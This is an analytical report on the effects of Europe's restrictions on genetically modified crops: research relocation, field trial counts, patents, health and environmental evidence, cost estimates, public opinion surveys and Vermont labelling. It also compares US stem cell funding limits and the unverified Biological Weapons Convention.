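The claim that research left Europe usually goes back to a 2003 study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The researchers asked companies and institutes working on farm and food biotechnology whether they had cancelled any GMO projects in the previous four years. *The regulatory regime and its impact on innovation activities in agro-food biotechnology* (Menrad 2004), a paper by a member of the team, reports that 39% of the 165 respondents had. Cancellations were more common among companies (67.5% of the 28 large ones and 54.5% of the 33 smaller ones) than among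 the 44 university institutes (25%) and the 37 public research institutes (21.6%). Press accounts gave 39%, 61% or two-thirds, depending on whether they meant all respondents, all companies or only the large ones.

Respondents most often blamed regulation, especially the unclear legal situation, and the uncertain market for products that consumers did not want. Roughly a fifth of them, or slightly fewer, gave each reason. Universities and public institutes tended to mention a lack of funding and doubts about whether the science would work (Mitchell, 2003, *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research*).

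These answers do not show how large the cancelled projects were, or whether they continued in another country. Companies also drop projects in ordinary times, and Menrad found no comparable American figures. The gap between companies and universities is more informative than the totals. A company needs a product it can sell, while a university can publish its results even if farmers may not plant the crop.

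### Field trials from 1991 to 2025

The same study counted the notifications that developers must send to a national authority before testing a modified plant outdoors in a field trial. National authorities approved these trials separately from the EU procedure for sales, so the freeze did not forbid them. But developers run many trials to collect data for a sales application, so they had less reason to run trials once applications stalled.

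Notifications of European field trials fell from 254 in 1998 to 61 in 2001, the 76% drop that Lheureux and Menrad reported in *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants* (2004). Mitchell gave 87%. Both percentages come from the 2003 study, but the 87% figure uses an estimate of 33 notifications for 2002, which the researchers based on a copy of the database made in February of that year. The European Commission's *GMO field trials in Europe and worldwide* (2008) later counted 56 for 2002, which makes the fall since 1998 about 78%. A third series, from Germany's Robert Koch Institute and reproduced by GMWatch (2002), fills in the missing years.

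| Year | Joint Research Centre study | Robert Koch Institute | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | – | 250 | 264 |
| 1998 | 254 | 251 | – |
| 1999 | – | 248 | – |
| 2000 | – | 145 | – |
| 2001 | 61 | 70 | – |
| 2002 | 33 (estimate) | 49 | 56 |

The sharp drop came in 2000, the first full planting season after the ministers' declarations of June 1999. The freeze or the supermarkets' rejection of modified ingredients could equally explain the timing, since both happened in the same months.

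In the United States, developers filed roughly 900 to 1,100 notifications a year. These totals are not directly comparable with Europe's, because American developers had to notify every year, while a European notification covered 2.6 years on average. The trends are easier to compare. American notifications peaked at 1,141 in 2002 and fell to 867 by 2007, so there was no collapse like Europe's. There was also no obvious surge after 1999, although the yearly variation could hide a modest number of trials displaced from Europe.

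European trials partly recovered after 2002, reaching 111 notifications in 2007. Some of the increase came from countries that had just joined the EU, and Spain, the busiest country, required a new notification every year. Large companies' share of notifications rose from about 35% in 2003 to almost 80% in 2007, while research institutes' share fell to 15%.

Trials then collapsed again. Meunier (2020), in *UE*, found more than 100 notifications in 2009, a steady decline from 2010, and only about ten a year from 2014. Ichim (2020), in *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs*, put the fall over the eight years to 2018 at 89%. The freeze alone does not easily explain this second collapse, because approvals had resumed in 2004 and the EU directive on trials had applied since 2002. However, the EU was still approving almost nothing for planting. By then a few companies ran most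 trials, so the numbers could fall quickly once those companies gave up on the European market.

Gene editing has since brought a small revival. Meunier counted 17 notifications from the July 2018 court ruling to May 2020. Seven were for gene-edited plants, and six of those came from public or non-profit institutes. *Field trials of NGT plants* (2026), by Testbiotech, a German group critical of genetic engineering, counts about 100 trials of gene-edited plants in Europe since 2016. The total includes the United Kingdom, where researchers no longer need formal approval for many such trials. Ohne Gentechnik's *Focus on Contamination Risks* (2026), which covers modified plants of all kinds, found 27 approved trials in six countries in the EU register for 2025. Researchers may not have planted all of them, but the number is well above that of the late 2010s, and it rose while the 2018 ruling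 still applied.

### Companies that moved and crops that nobody finished

By 2003 the European Commission was saying that large biotech companies had moved research and field trials out of the EU (Times Higher Education, *Lack of information and public scepticism on agricultural biotechnology*). In 2004 Syngenta moved its crop biotechnology research from Jealott's Hill in England to North Carolina.

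The best-known departure is BASF, the German chemical company, which announced in January 2012 that it would move the headquarters of its plant science business from Limburgerhof in Germany to North Carolina. It closed two smaller sites, in Germany and Sweden, and cut about 140 jobs in Europe. Farmers Weekly's *Number of GM field trials in Europe in decline* describes this as relocating the research division to the United States, which slightly overstates the move because BASF kept research centres in Ghent and Berlin.

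In the same announcement, BASF stopped developing crops meant only for European farmers, including a potato that resists late blight. The headquarters jobs moved to North Carolina, but work on the potato did not resume there, because BASF had designed it for a market it was giving up. Monsanto made a similar decision in 2013, when it said it would withdraw almost all its pending applications to grow new modified crops in the EU. Such decisions remove research from Europe without adding any elsewhere. They help explain why European trials could fall so far without a matching rise in America, where companies had no reason to run trials meant to support European applications.

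After the 2018 ruling, Bayer and BASF said they would pursue gene-edited crops outside Europe. This mostly meant continuing where they already were, because BASF ran its plant science from North Carolina and Bayer had just bought Monsanto, whose laboratories were mainly in the United States. The Irish Times' *Bayer's ambitions boosted by relaxation of EU gene-edited crop rules* (2026) reports that Bayer had avoided applying for any European trials of gene-edited crops, and that such crops grown in Europe were unlikely to reach supermarkets before the 2030s. Even if the 2026 law persuades companies to return, they will still need several years of testing under European conditions.

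### Patents and publications

The figures in *CRISPR Technology 2025*, a report for the Swiss patent office (Modder and Palazzoli, 2025), offer little evidence that Europe's crop laws explain its small share of the world's CRISPR patents. Supporters of looser rules often blame those laws.

One count of CRISPR patents groups applications for the same invention into families and assigns each family to the place where the applicant first filed. Of 23,696 families, 50% were first filed in China, 36% in the United States and under 3% at the European Patent Office. For CRISPR in plants, the count excludes the many Chinese patents that nobody extended abroad, which leaves the United States with 59%, China with 11% and the European Patent Office with 5%. Excluding such patents from the overall total raises the European Patent Office's share to about 5% too. Europe is therefore roughly as weak in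 CRISPR as a whole, including its medical uses, as it is in CRISPR for plants, so crop restrictions cannot be the main reason for this wider weakness.

The place of first filing is only a rough guide to where the research happened, because a European company may file first in the United States. Europe does far better in the European Patent Office's own figures. In 2025, applicants from the EPO's member states, which include Switzerland and the United Kingdom, filed 59% of its plant biotechnology applications, compared with 42% of its biotechnology applications overall, according to the EPO's *Insight into plant biotechnology* (2026). But applicants everywhere favour their home office. American companies also have less reason to pay for a European patent on a crop they cannot sell to European farmers, which would raise Europe's share without more European research.

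Publications show a similar ranking. *Making greater use of the potential of new technologies in crop production* (2024) summarises an analysis by a commission of experts that advises the German government. The analysis covers papers on CRISPR in crops that appeared in leading journals between 2012 and 2022, and puts China clearly ahead, the United States second and Germany a distant third. The commission blames outdated law for Europe's unused potential, but third place is respectable for a country where almost nobody could grow the resulting plants commercially. *Mapping CRISPR research, innovation, and diffusion activities in agriculture* (Zyontz, 2024), the study behind the comparison, found very good German scholarship and established companies that patent, but little evidence that universities and companies worked together to create products or new firms. The restrictions may well have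 contributed to that, since investors had little reason to back a start-up whose crop might wait years for approval.

Basic research showed one earlier sign of damage. Menrad cites an analysis in which plant biotechnology was the only branch of European biotechnology to lose ground in scientific publications during the late 1990s, and he attributes this to the unclear legal situation. The freeze can explain only part of this loss, because many papers published by 2000 reported work that began before October 1998.

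### Law, shoppers, vandals and mergers

Legal uncertainty and consumer rejection are hard to separate, because governments blocked approvals partly to satisfy voters. BASF's starch potato, Amflora, offers a rare chance to separate them. BASF gave it up in 2012 even though the EU's approval still stood, and said that most consumers, farmers and politicians in many parts of Europe still did not accept the technology.

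Crop destruction particularly affected outdoor research. In the Commission's 2008 report, national authorities said that vandals had damaged many trials, which then ended early. Small companies and institutes could least afford the losses or the cost of guards. The public register probably made the problem worse, since anyone can look up the exact location of a trial. GMWatch's *New EU rules fail to halt fall in GM research* (2004) reports on a Commission review that found that fear of "malicious destruction" discouraged planting, although the trials had shown nothing unusual.

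Mergers also led companies to close laboratories. Syngenta was formed in 2000, when a Swiss and a British-Swedish company combined their farm businesses, so it had duplicate sites to close regardless of the law. But the merger does not explain why the American laboratory stayed open. The size of the American market for modified seed was probably a large part of the reason.

Some projects would have failed anywhere. The share of European trials involving crops with altered nutrients or other changes in quality fell after the mid-1990s, to 12% in 2001. In the United States, which had no freeze, the share for food and industrial qualities also fell, from about 30% in 1995 to 17% in 2001. Such crops were expensive to develop, and farmers had to keep them separate from ordinary harvests.

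### What stayed in Europe

Three-quarters of the university institutes in the 2003 survey had cancelled nothing. European laboratories were still modifying a wide range of plants, and 11% of their projects aimed to make medicines or other health products in plants. European scientists could do this early work at home, but field trials of plants that made these products were much more common in the United States. Lheureux and Menrad found only 16 such trials in Europe from 1991 to 2001, while the US Department of Agriculture issued permits covering 315 between 1991 and mid-2002.

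Medical biotechnology grew throughout the freeze, although EU law on laboratory work with GMOs covered medical and plant researchers alike. This suggests that having a special law for GMOs did not by itself drive researchers away. Crop developers also faced an approval system that did not produce decisions and customers who did not want the product. Europeans rejected modified food in the same opinion surveys in which they strongly supported medical uses.

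Plant breeding also stayed in Europe. The EPO puts average research spending at European breeding companies at 16% of turnover, comparable to the pharmaceutical industry. Much of that money pays for crossing and selecting plants without genetic modification, so some of the research that Europe seemed to lose probably shifted to these methods.

### Researchers who followed embryo rules

Human embryo research is easier to move than a crop programme because cells and skills do not depend on the local climate. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for embryonic stem cell research to cell lines that already existed. Private and state funding remained legal. Shortly before this, Roger Pedersen, a leading stem cell scientist at the University of California, San Francisco, had announced that he was leaving for Cambridge, England, where he could work on embryonic stem cells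 with public funding.

In *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), the economists Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern compared the number of American publications on human embryonic stem cells with the number they would have expected without the funding limit, which they estimated from related research. American output fell 35 to 40% short of that estimate, mostly between 2001 and 2003. It then recovered, largely through researchers at elite universities and those who worked with foreign partners. California's voters helped by approving $3 billion for stem cell research in 2004. The funding limit seems to have delayed American research by a few years and increased collaboration abroad, without causing a lasting loss of the field.

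Some embryonic stem cell research stayed in Germany, although criminal law restricted it. Destroying embryos to make stem cell lines is a crime there, but since 2002 scientists have been able to import lines that foreign laboratories made before a cut-off date. When the permitted lines became outdated, parliament moved the date from the start of 2002 to May 2007.

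## Effects on safety

Nobody has identified an illness that Europe's restrictions on genetically modified crops prevented, though the restrictions probably spared some farmland wildlife. They also cost farmers and consumers money, but the best-known estimates of how much are less reliable than they appear. Biological weapons could kill far more people than any of these crops, yet the UN treaty banning such weapons has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it for years.

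### Evidence on health

The most thorough review of modified crops is *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016) by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The review committee of 20 heard 80 speakers and read more than 700 submitted comments and documents. Nearly all the review's data came from maize, soybeans and cotton that resisted insects, tolerated a weedkiller, or both, because farmers grew few other modified crops.

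The committee reviewed experiments in which researchers fed modified crops to animals. Many used too few animals to detect a modest effect, but the committee judged that together they gave sufficient evidence that the crops did not harm the animals. Livestock health records from before and after farmers began using modified feed also showed no ill effects. Chemical tests found some differences between modified plants and their ordinary counterparts, but these were within the range found among conventional varieties.

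The committee also compared disease trends in the United States and Canada, where people had eaten modified food since the mid-1990s, with trends in the United Kingdom and western Europe, where people had eaten little of it. Cancer rates changed in similar ways in both regions. Autism and coeliac disease rose in Britain much as they did in the United States. The committee found no link between modified food and obesity, diabetes, kidney disease or allergies. It concluded that no evidence suggested that the modified foods on sale were riskier than conventional ones.

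The committee added that any new food may have subtle effects that careful study misses, and that some effects take years to develop. Allergies are especially hard to predict, because no animal test exists for them and people may react to a protein they have never eaten. The committee also left open a dispute about glyphosate, the weedkiller that most herbicide-tolerant crops are designed to survive. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it as probably carcinogenic, while the EU's food safety agency thought a cancer risk unlikely.

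The European Commission's *A decade of EU-funded GMO research* (2010) similarly concluded that GMOs are "not per se more risky" than conventional breeding. It summarises 50 projects that received about €200 million from the EU between 2001 and 2010, but its conclusion also draws on earlier work, for a total of more than 130 projects over 25 years. The EU funded this research while its member governments were blocking the crops, so critics cannot easily dismiss it as industry propaganda.

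The volume is weaker evidence than the American review, however, because it collects project summaries and does not systematically review the wider literature. Some of the projects developed new crops or studied public communication, and did not test safety. The conclusion also concerns the technique in general, so it does not show that every product is safe. Marc Van Montagu, a pioneer of plant genetic engineering who introduced the chapter on the environment, admitted that he and his colleagues had been reluctant to spend time and money studying environmental effects.

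*The global scientific consensus on genetically modified crop risk assessments* (Favaratto, Gleim and Smyth, 2026) counts 4,485 risk assessments in 72 countries and reports that none found a higher risk than from conventional crops. But the paper estimated the number of assessments by counting approvals, so the total could not include crops that a regulator refused or that a company dropped after a bad test.

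In the 1990s the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred put a Brazil nut gene into soybeans to make them more nutritious as animal feed. Tests showed that blood from people allergic to Brazil nuts reacted to the soybeans, and the company abandoned them. In this case, testing before sale probably prevented harm without a ban.

### What a clean record can rule out

Because North Americans ate modified food for decades while Europeans mostly avoided it, the two regions form a rough natural experiment. Comparing their disease rates is a good way to detect large effects, but not small ones. Suppose a disease strikes 10 in every 100,000 people a year, or about 34,000 Americans. If modified food raised that rate by half, there would be 17,000 extra cases every year, and American rates would rise noticeably relative to European ones. If it raised the rate by 1%, there would be 340 extra cases, and changes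 in diet, smoking or diagnosis could easily hide them.

Rare harms are easier to find if they are distinctive. Doctors would probably notice a few hundred cases of a strange new illness, but not a few hundred extra cases of a common one. Slow harms are even harder to detect, because the National Academies had about 20 years of data, which is too little to reveal a disease that takes 40 years to develop.

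The comparison is therefore strong evidence that modified food is not making large numbers of people ill, but it cannot rule out small or delayed effects. Nobody can rule these out for a new conventional potato either, and regulators do not normally keep such potatoes off the market for that reason. The clean record also covers only the traits that people have eaten, so it is weak evidence about, for example, a crop engineered to produce a medicine. This is a good argument for assessing new traits individually, but not for a freeze on all modified crops.

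### Weeds, wildlife and escaped genes

Researchers have found more environmental problems than health problems. The National Academies found that some weeds had evolved resistance to the weedkiller glyphosate in many places where farmers sprayed it on tolerant crops year after year. Farmers then needed other weedkillers or more ploughing. Insects have also evolved resistance to the bacterial toxins in modified crops. In India, the pink bollworm, a cotton pest, is now widely resistant to two of these toxins.

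To delay insects from becoming resistant to the toxin in these crops, the United States required the plants to make enough of it to kill partly resistant insects, and required farmers to plant some ordinary crop nearby as a refuge. Ordinary insects survived in the refuge and mated with the rare resistant ones, so most of the offspring were still vulnerable. The committee found that this worked where farmers followed the rule, and that fields of insect-resistant crops tended to have a greater variety of insects than ordinary fields treated with insecticide.

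The best evidence that Europe's caution prevented some damage comes from Britain's Farm Scale Evaluations, which reported in 2003. Researchers split about 60 fields of each crop in half, sowing one half with a weedkiller-tolerant variety and the other with a conventional one. Tolerant beet and spring oilseed rape had fewer weeds and weed seeds, which left less food for some insects and birds. Tolerant maize had more weeds than conventional maize, whose usual weedkiller was harsher. The harm came from the spraying and differed by crop, so the results supported limits on particular crops and weedkillers. They also showed that the governments that wanted to take effects on wildlife into account had identified a real problem.

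Gene flow, the spread of a crop's genes through pollen or seed, is common in both modified and conventional crops. In 2003, pollen from Oregon test fields of a lawn grass modified to tolerate the weedkiller glyphosate travelled up to 21 kilometres, and the grass later established itself in the wild. It was a nuisance to people who had relied on glyphosate to clear irrigation ditches, but it did not devastate other plants. Several of the projects summarised by the European Commission studied gene flow, including one that tested the risk of modified rice crossing with weedy rice in Spain and Italy.

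The National Academies found no conclusive evidence that modified crops had caused environmental problems, but said that long-term changes were often hard to explain. For example, the number of monarch butterflies had fallen, and their caterpillars eat milkweed, which glyphosate kills. Studies had not shown that glyphosate caused the decline, but researchers disagreed about whether it had played any part.

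### Estimates of lost harvests and pesticide savings

To estimate what restrictions cost, economists need to know what modified crops achieve where farmers grow them. The most cited figures come from *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Klümper and Qaim, 2014), which combined 147 studies from around the world that compared modified soybeans, maize or cotton with conventional versions. On average, modified crops raised yields by 22% and farmers' profits by 68%, and cut pesticide use by 37%. These effects differed greatly between the two main traits.

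| Average change | Insect-resistant crops | Weedkiller-tolerant crops |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | +25% | +9% |
| Quantity of pesticide, including weedkiller | −42% | +2% (not statistically significant) |
| Farmer's profit | +69% | +64% (not statistically significant) |

Yields rose because pests and weeds did less damage, so the gain depends on how bad the damage was before. After controlling for other factors, the gain was 14 percentage points higher in developing countries than in rich ones.

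The method has weaknesses. Many of the original studies did not report how variable their results were, so Klümper and Qaim could not give more weight to the precise ones. Farmers who choose modified seed may also be better farmers, which would inflate the estimated gain. Studies published in journals also tended to show larger gains. Klümper and Qaim's equation predicts that a farm survey of an insect-resistant crop in a rich country would show a yield gain of about 18% if it appeared in a journal, but only about 6% if it did not. They suggest that some of the reports published outside journals, including those by campaign groups, were of poor quality. Journals may also prefer striking results.

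Other evidence points to smaller gains. A 2018 analysis, *Impact of genetically engineered maize on agronomic, environmental and toxicological traits*, found a yield increase of 10.1%, compared with 18.1% for maize in Klümper and Qaim's data. It cites an increase of only 5.6% in Spain, the EU's main grower. The National Academies accepted that the crops protected yields but saw no change in the long-term rate at which American yields were rising.

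The 37% cut in pesticide use is even less suitable as a global figure, because 108 of the 121 observations behind it concerned insect-resistant crops, although weedkiller-tolerant crops are also very widespread. *Genetically modified (GM) crop use 1996–2024* (Brookes, 2026) estimates the worldwide reduction at 6.5%, or 867 million kilograms over 28 years. About half of that came from insect-resistant cotton, which few European farmers could grow anyway. Brookes works for a consultancy that has long published favourable estimates of modified crops, so he had no obvious reason to understate the reduction. Weight is a crude measure, because some pesticides can be much more toxic per kilogram than others. Brookes estimates a 15.3% reduction in environmental impact, using an index that accounts for these differences.

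In a randomised trial in Bangladesh, Ahmed, Hoddinott and colleagues (2021) gave farmers in some villages insect-resistant aubergines to grow and farmers in other villages conventional ones, so the results were not skewed by better farmers choosing modified seed. Yields were about 50% higher with the modified plants. India had halted the release of the same kind of aubergine in 2010. The largest losses from restrictions are therefore probably in poor countries with severe pest problems rather than in Europe.

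Assessment is also expensive. An industry estimate cited by Favaratto and colleagues puts the cost of regulation at $43.2 million for each new trait, more than a third of the cost of developing it. Large companies can recover this from maize or soybeans, but a public institute working on a minor African crop may not be able to pay it.

### The estimate for European emissions

*Genetically modified crops support climate change mitigation* (Kovak, Blaustein-Rejto and Qaim, 2022) estimated how much Europe's restrictions on these crops add to greenhouse gas emissions. It assumed that EU farmers would otherwise grow modified versions of five crops, including maize and soybeans, as widely as American farmers do. Because European yields would be higher, farmers elsewhere could meet the same demand with less land and leave more forest and grassland uncleared. The estimated reduction in emissions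 was 33 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, or about 7.5% of the EU's agricultural emissions.

Most of that saving depends on land outside Europe, which nobody can observe directly. If higher yields made crops cheaper, people might use more of them, such as to feed more livestock, and less land would be saved. The estimate also depends on yield gains that Europe may not achieve. Corn borers are a serious problem only in some regions, and European farmers who are free to plant modified maize have been planting less of it. *An assessment of the linkages between GM crop biotechnology and climate change* (Smyth, Phillips and Castle, 2024) is favourable to the technology but describes the evidence on climate as still evolving. The 33 million tonnes is best read as what Europe could save if its farmers adopted the crops widely, yields rose as hoped and the spared land stayed wild.

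### Golden rice

Golden rice contains added genes that make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A blinds and kills many children in poor countries. Scientists announced the rice in 2000, but more than a decade later no country was growing it.

Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated that India lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade because of the delay to Golden Rice. They assumed that a government weighing costs and benefits will postpone an irreversible decision if it sees large enough costs in going ahead. On that assumption, India's government must have perceived costs of at least $199 million a year to justify the delay, and they took this figure as a measure of the opponents' influence.

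India had no finished golden rice to approve in 2002, but the calculation assumes that the rice was ready in the early 2000s and that politics alone held it back. The first version contained little beta-carotene. A version with up to 23 times as much followed in 2005, but breeders still had to cross it into varieties that farmers wanted. In 2014 the International Rice Research Institute reported that its golden rice had yielded less than local varieties in field trials.

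Regulation slowed work on golden rice because researchers needed permits for trials and had to choose one version early to limit the cost of testing. Protesters also destroyed a trial in the Philippines in 2013. The country approved planting in 2021, but a court revoked the permit in April 2024. The restrictions probably caused deaths, but far fewer than they would have if a working crop had been available for the whole period. International restrictions can be only partly responsible, since no treaty or EU law prevented India from approving golden rice.

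### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It forbids its nearly 190 member states to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire microbes or toxins in types and amounts that have no peaceful justification, or weapons to deliver them. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use of biological weapons in war.

The ban depends on purpose because medical researchers need dangerous microbes to develop vaccines and treatments. A ban based on purpose also covers organisms that nobody had made in 1972. But it makes violations hard to prove, since the same laboratory could serve a vaccine or weapons programme.

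The Convention has no inspectors. A government that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. The Soviet Union, then a permanent member, had helped negotiate the treaty, yet it expanded its weapons programme at about the time it joined, partly under the cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat that came to employ tens of thousands of people.

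In April 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. The United States suspected an accident at a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. The Convention gave nobody the right to inspect the site. In 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had been responsible. American and Russian researchers later found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

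Starting in 1989, defectors revealed the wider programme. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the Convention's lack of verification and reliance on self-reporting let the violation go undetected. Inspectors might have missed weapons work hidden among civilian laboratories, but after the deaths in Sverdlovsk they would at least have known where to look.

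### The failed protocol and the talks of 2026

In 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol that would add inspections. The 2001 draft would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, accept visits to them, and allow investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected it that July. American officials argued that inspections would not catch a determined cheat but would expose companies' trade secrets and the country's own work on defences against biological attack.

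The first objection had some merit, because a state can make a biological weapon in a small space and quickly remove the evidence. The second was a less convincing reason for having no inspections at all. Inspectors have visited chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997, and the industry has tolerated them. The American rejection ended the talks, and governments did not formally return to verification until 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention.

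The group works by consensus. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes broad support for the draft, with objections in recent sessions from Iran and Russia. At the August session, the United States also questioned references to "legally-binding" verification measures. In another long dispute, some countries want easier access to biological materials and technology for peaceful uses, while others want to keep the right to refuse exports that could help someone make weapons, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

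CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that delegates had provisionally agreed on 93.5% of the text by late August, but no part of the text counts unless governments accept the whole. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the conference that created the group, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The group's last session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026, and its report goes to a conference of all the members in 2027.

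Even if the talks succeeded, they would not bring inspectors soon, because the draft mainly lists verification issues for governments to discuss next. It would also set up one body to review new science and another to promote cooperation. The science is moving faster than the talks. The group's chair opened the August session by citing reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature.

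CBW Events credits the Convention with a major part in preventing the widespread adoption of biological weapons that many people had feared. Almost every state has joined, and no government openly claims a right to have such weapons. It is uncertain how much the treaty contributed, because many armed forces doubted that the weapons were useful, and the United States had renounced its own programme in 1969, before the treaty existed. The ban, which had no inspections, probably reinforced the restraint of governments that had little interest in these weapons, but it did not stop the government that wanted them most.

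### How strictness compared with danger

Across these cases, the strictness of restrictions depended more on whom governments could control than on how dangerous the activity was. A company needs permission to sell maize in Europe, so officials can block the sale by not answering, whereas a government building a secret weapon does not ask for permission. The EU could therefore hold up sweet maize that its own scientists considered safe, while nobody could inspect a military laboratory even after dozens of people had died nearby.

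Europe's treatment of modified crops was easiest to defend in the 1990s, when there was little experience with them. Testing each new crop was reasonable then, as the brazil nut soybean shows. As evidence accumulated, the health case for blocking familiar types became very weak, but governments continued to block them. Some did so to protect wildlife or traditional farming, and evidence that the crops were safe to eat did not address those concerns. The British field results would have justified restricting herbicide-tolerant beet and oilseed rape, but not insect-resistant maize.

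UN decisions also matched the danger poorly, because they were stricter on sterile seeds than on gene drives, which are much harder to contain. The bans on heritable genome editing match the danger better. The technique is still unsafe, and few couples need it, so a ban now does patients little harm. That could change if editing becomes reliable and the bans stay the same.

The graded Asilomar rules came closest to matching the strictness of the rules to the danger of the experiment. But they dealt with accidents by researchers who mostly wanted to comply, and they would not have stopped Biopreparat.

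## Effects on public trust

In European surveys, support for genetically modified food fell around the time the EU's freeze began, partly recovered while the freeze was in force, and fell again after strict new rules replaced it. Over the same years, Europeans came to think better of the governments and companies that dealt with biotechnology. These results do not fit well with the argument, often made by supporters of strict rules, that the rules reassure the public, or with critics' reply that special treatment makes people think a product is dangerous.

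### What the surveys asked

Most of the evidence comes from Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, which covered biotechnology seven times between 1991 and 2010. Interviewers questioned 30,800 people in 32 countries for the last round. The European Commission's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010*, an analysis by George Gaskell and other social scientists, tracks the share of people who agreed that genetically modified food "should be encouraged". This is a demanding test, because someone willing to let shops sell the food might still disagree that it should be encouraged.

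Survey answers depend heavily on the wording of the question. In 2010, 23% of people in the EU agreed that genetically modified food should be encouraged, 61% disagreed and 16% did not know. Yet 53% said "biotechnology and genetic engineering" would have a positive effect on our way of life over the next 20 years, when asked to choose between a positive effect, a negative effect and no effect, according to the European Commission's *Biotechnology* (2010). Until 2005, interviewers had asked half the sample about "biotechnology" and the other half about "genetic engineering", so the 2010 answers to this question are not strictly comparable with earlier ones.

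### Support before, during and after the freeze

The table gives the percentage of people with an opinion who agreed that genetically modified food should be encouraged. The last row is a simple average of the 15 countries that were EU members throughout, so Luxembourg has the same weight as Germany.

| | 1996 | 1999 | 2002 | 2005 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 22 | 26 | 33 | 24 | 23 |
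| Denmark | 33 | 33 | 35 | 31 | 32 |
| France | 43 | 28 | 28 | 23 | 16 |
| Germany | 47 | 42 | 40 | 22 | 22 |
| Greece | 49 | 21 | 26 | 14 | 10 |
| Spain | 66 | 58 | 61 | 53 | 35 |
| United Kingdom | 52 | 37 | 46 | 35 | 44 |
| Average of 15 countries | 50 | 39 | 42 | 32 | 28 |

Support fell in 13 of the 15 countries between 1996 and 1999. The freeze began in October 1998, between the two surveys, so they cannot show how much of the fall came before it. In Austria and Denmark, whose governments were among the most consistently opposed to the crops, most people already opposed genetically modified food in 1996.

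By 2002, with the freeze on approvals still in force, support for modified food had risen in eight countries and fallen in six. It then fell in 13 countries between 2002 and 2005, when the EU introduced strict labelling rules and resumed approvals. If strict rules were enough to reassure people, support should have risen. The rules may have had a small benefit that was hidden because the return of approvals put modified food back in the news.

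The European Commission noted that support for genetically modified food in 2010 tended to be higher in countries where farmers grew modified crops and lower in countries that banned them. The bans may have made people more suspicious, or governments may have banned the crops because voters were already suspicious. In Austria, the suspicion came first, since only 22% of people supported modified food before the EU approved the first maize that Austria banned. Germany banned MON810 maize in 2009, but support there was 22% in both 2005 and 2010. Spanish farmers kept growing the same maize, and support in Spain fell by 18 points over that period.

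### Medical uses

Europeans were much more favourable to medical biotechnology. In 2010, 63% approved of research on embryonic stem cells and 64% approved of gene therapy. However, these questions let respondents approve "as long as this is regulated by strict laws", an option the food question did not offer. For gene therapy, 52% chose that answer and only 11% approved without special laws.

This is the best survey evidence that rules reassure people, since most supporters made their approval depend on them. But it records only what people said they wanted, and modified food had little support in 2010 even though strict laws already covered it. Treatments more likely won greater support than modified food because patients could see how they would benefit, while shoppers gained little from soybeans that made weeding easier for farmers.

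### Mad cow disease, campaigns, shops and benefits

Many accounts blame BSE. *The origins of the debate*, a chapter on the British controversy, says people's attitudes to modified crops seem to reflect several government and corporate failures, including BSE. The British government admitted the danger to people in March 1996, but more than half of Britons with an opinion still supported modified food that autumn, so BSE did not turn people against it immediately. It probably made them less willing to believe officials who later said modified soybeans were safe.

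Campaigners had an advantage in that argument. In 1999, Eurobarometer asked whether various groups were doing a good job for society. Among people with an opinion, yes answers exceeded no answers by 54 percentage points for environmental groups campaigning against biotechnology and by 22 points for national governments. For the biotechnology industry, no answers exceeded yes answers by 12 points.

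Supermarkets responded to public opinion and probably reinforced it. Once they had removed modified ingredients from their own brands, shoppers had few chances to get used to such ingredients. Britain's modified tomato purée was clearly labelled and cost less than ordinary purée, and it sold well until the wider controversy. Shoppers could see its benefit and choose whether to buy it, which they could not do with the unlabelled soybeans.

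People in the 2010 survey objected in good part to moving genes between unrelated species, which more than three-quarters of them considered unnatural. Interviewers described apples that would need less pesticide because scientists had given them a resistance gene. Among people with an opinion, 55% wanted to encourage the apples if the gene came from wild apples, and 33% if it came from a bacterium or an animal. For modified food in general, the figure was 27%. The stated benefit may explain the six points between 27% and 33%, but the source of the gene made a difference of 22 points.

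### Labels in Vermont

Many scientific organisations in the United States opposed compulsory labels on genetically engineered food because they feared that shoppers would read them as warnings. Researchers could test this in Vermont, the only state where such a law took effect. From 1 July 2016, packaged food of this kind had to state that it was "produced using genetic engineering", or partially so. A federal law overrode the requirement within weeks, but labelled packages stayed on the shelves for months.

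*Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food* (Kolodinsky and Lusk, 2018) combined 7,871 survey responses from three rounds before the labels and two after. It used difference-in-differences, a method that here compares the change in Vermont with the change elsewhere over the same period. On a scale from 1 to 5, average opposition fell from 3.85 to 3.62 in Vermont and rose from 3.23 to 3.27 in the rest of the country. Opposition in Vermont fell by about 0.28 points relative to the rest of the country.

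The study's headline figure, a 19% reduction in opposition, comes from a model that estimates a drop of 0.59 points, about twice the drop in the simple comparison. The model includes a separate trend for Vermont. Opposition there was rising before the labels appeared, so the model in effect compares later opposition with the level it would have reached if the rise had continued. Kolodinsky and Lusk calculated the 19% by dividing the drop by the level of opposition after labelling. Dividing it by the level their model predicts without labels gives 16%, and the simple comparison gives about 7%.

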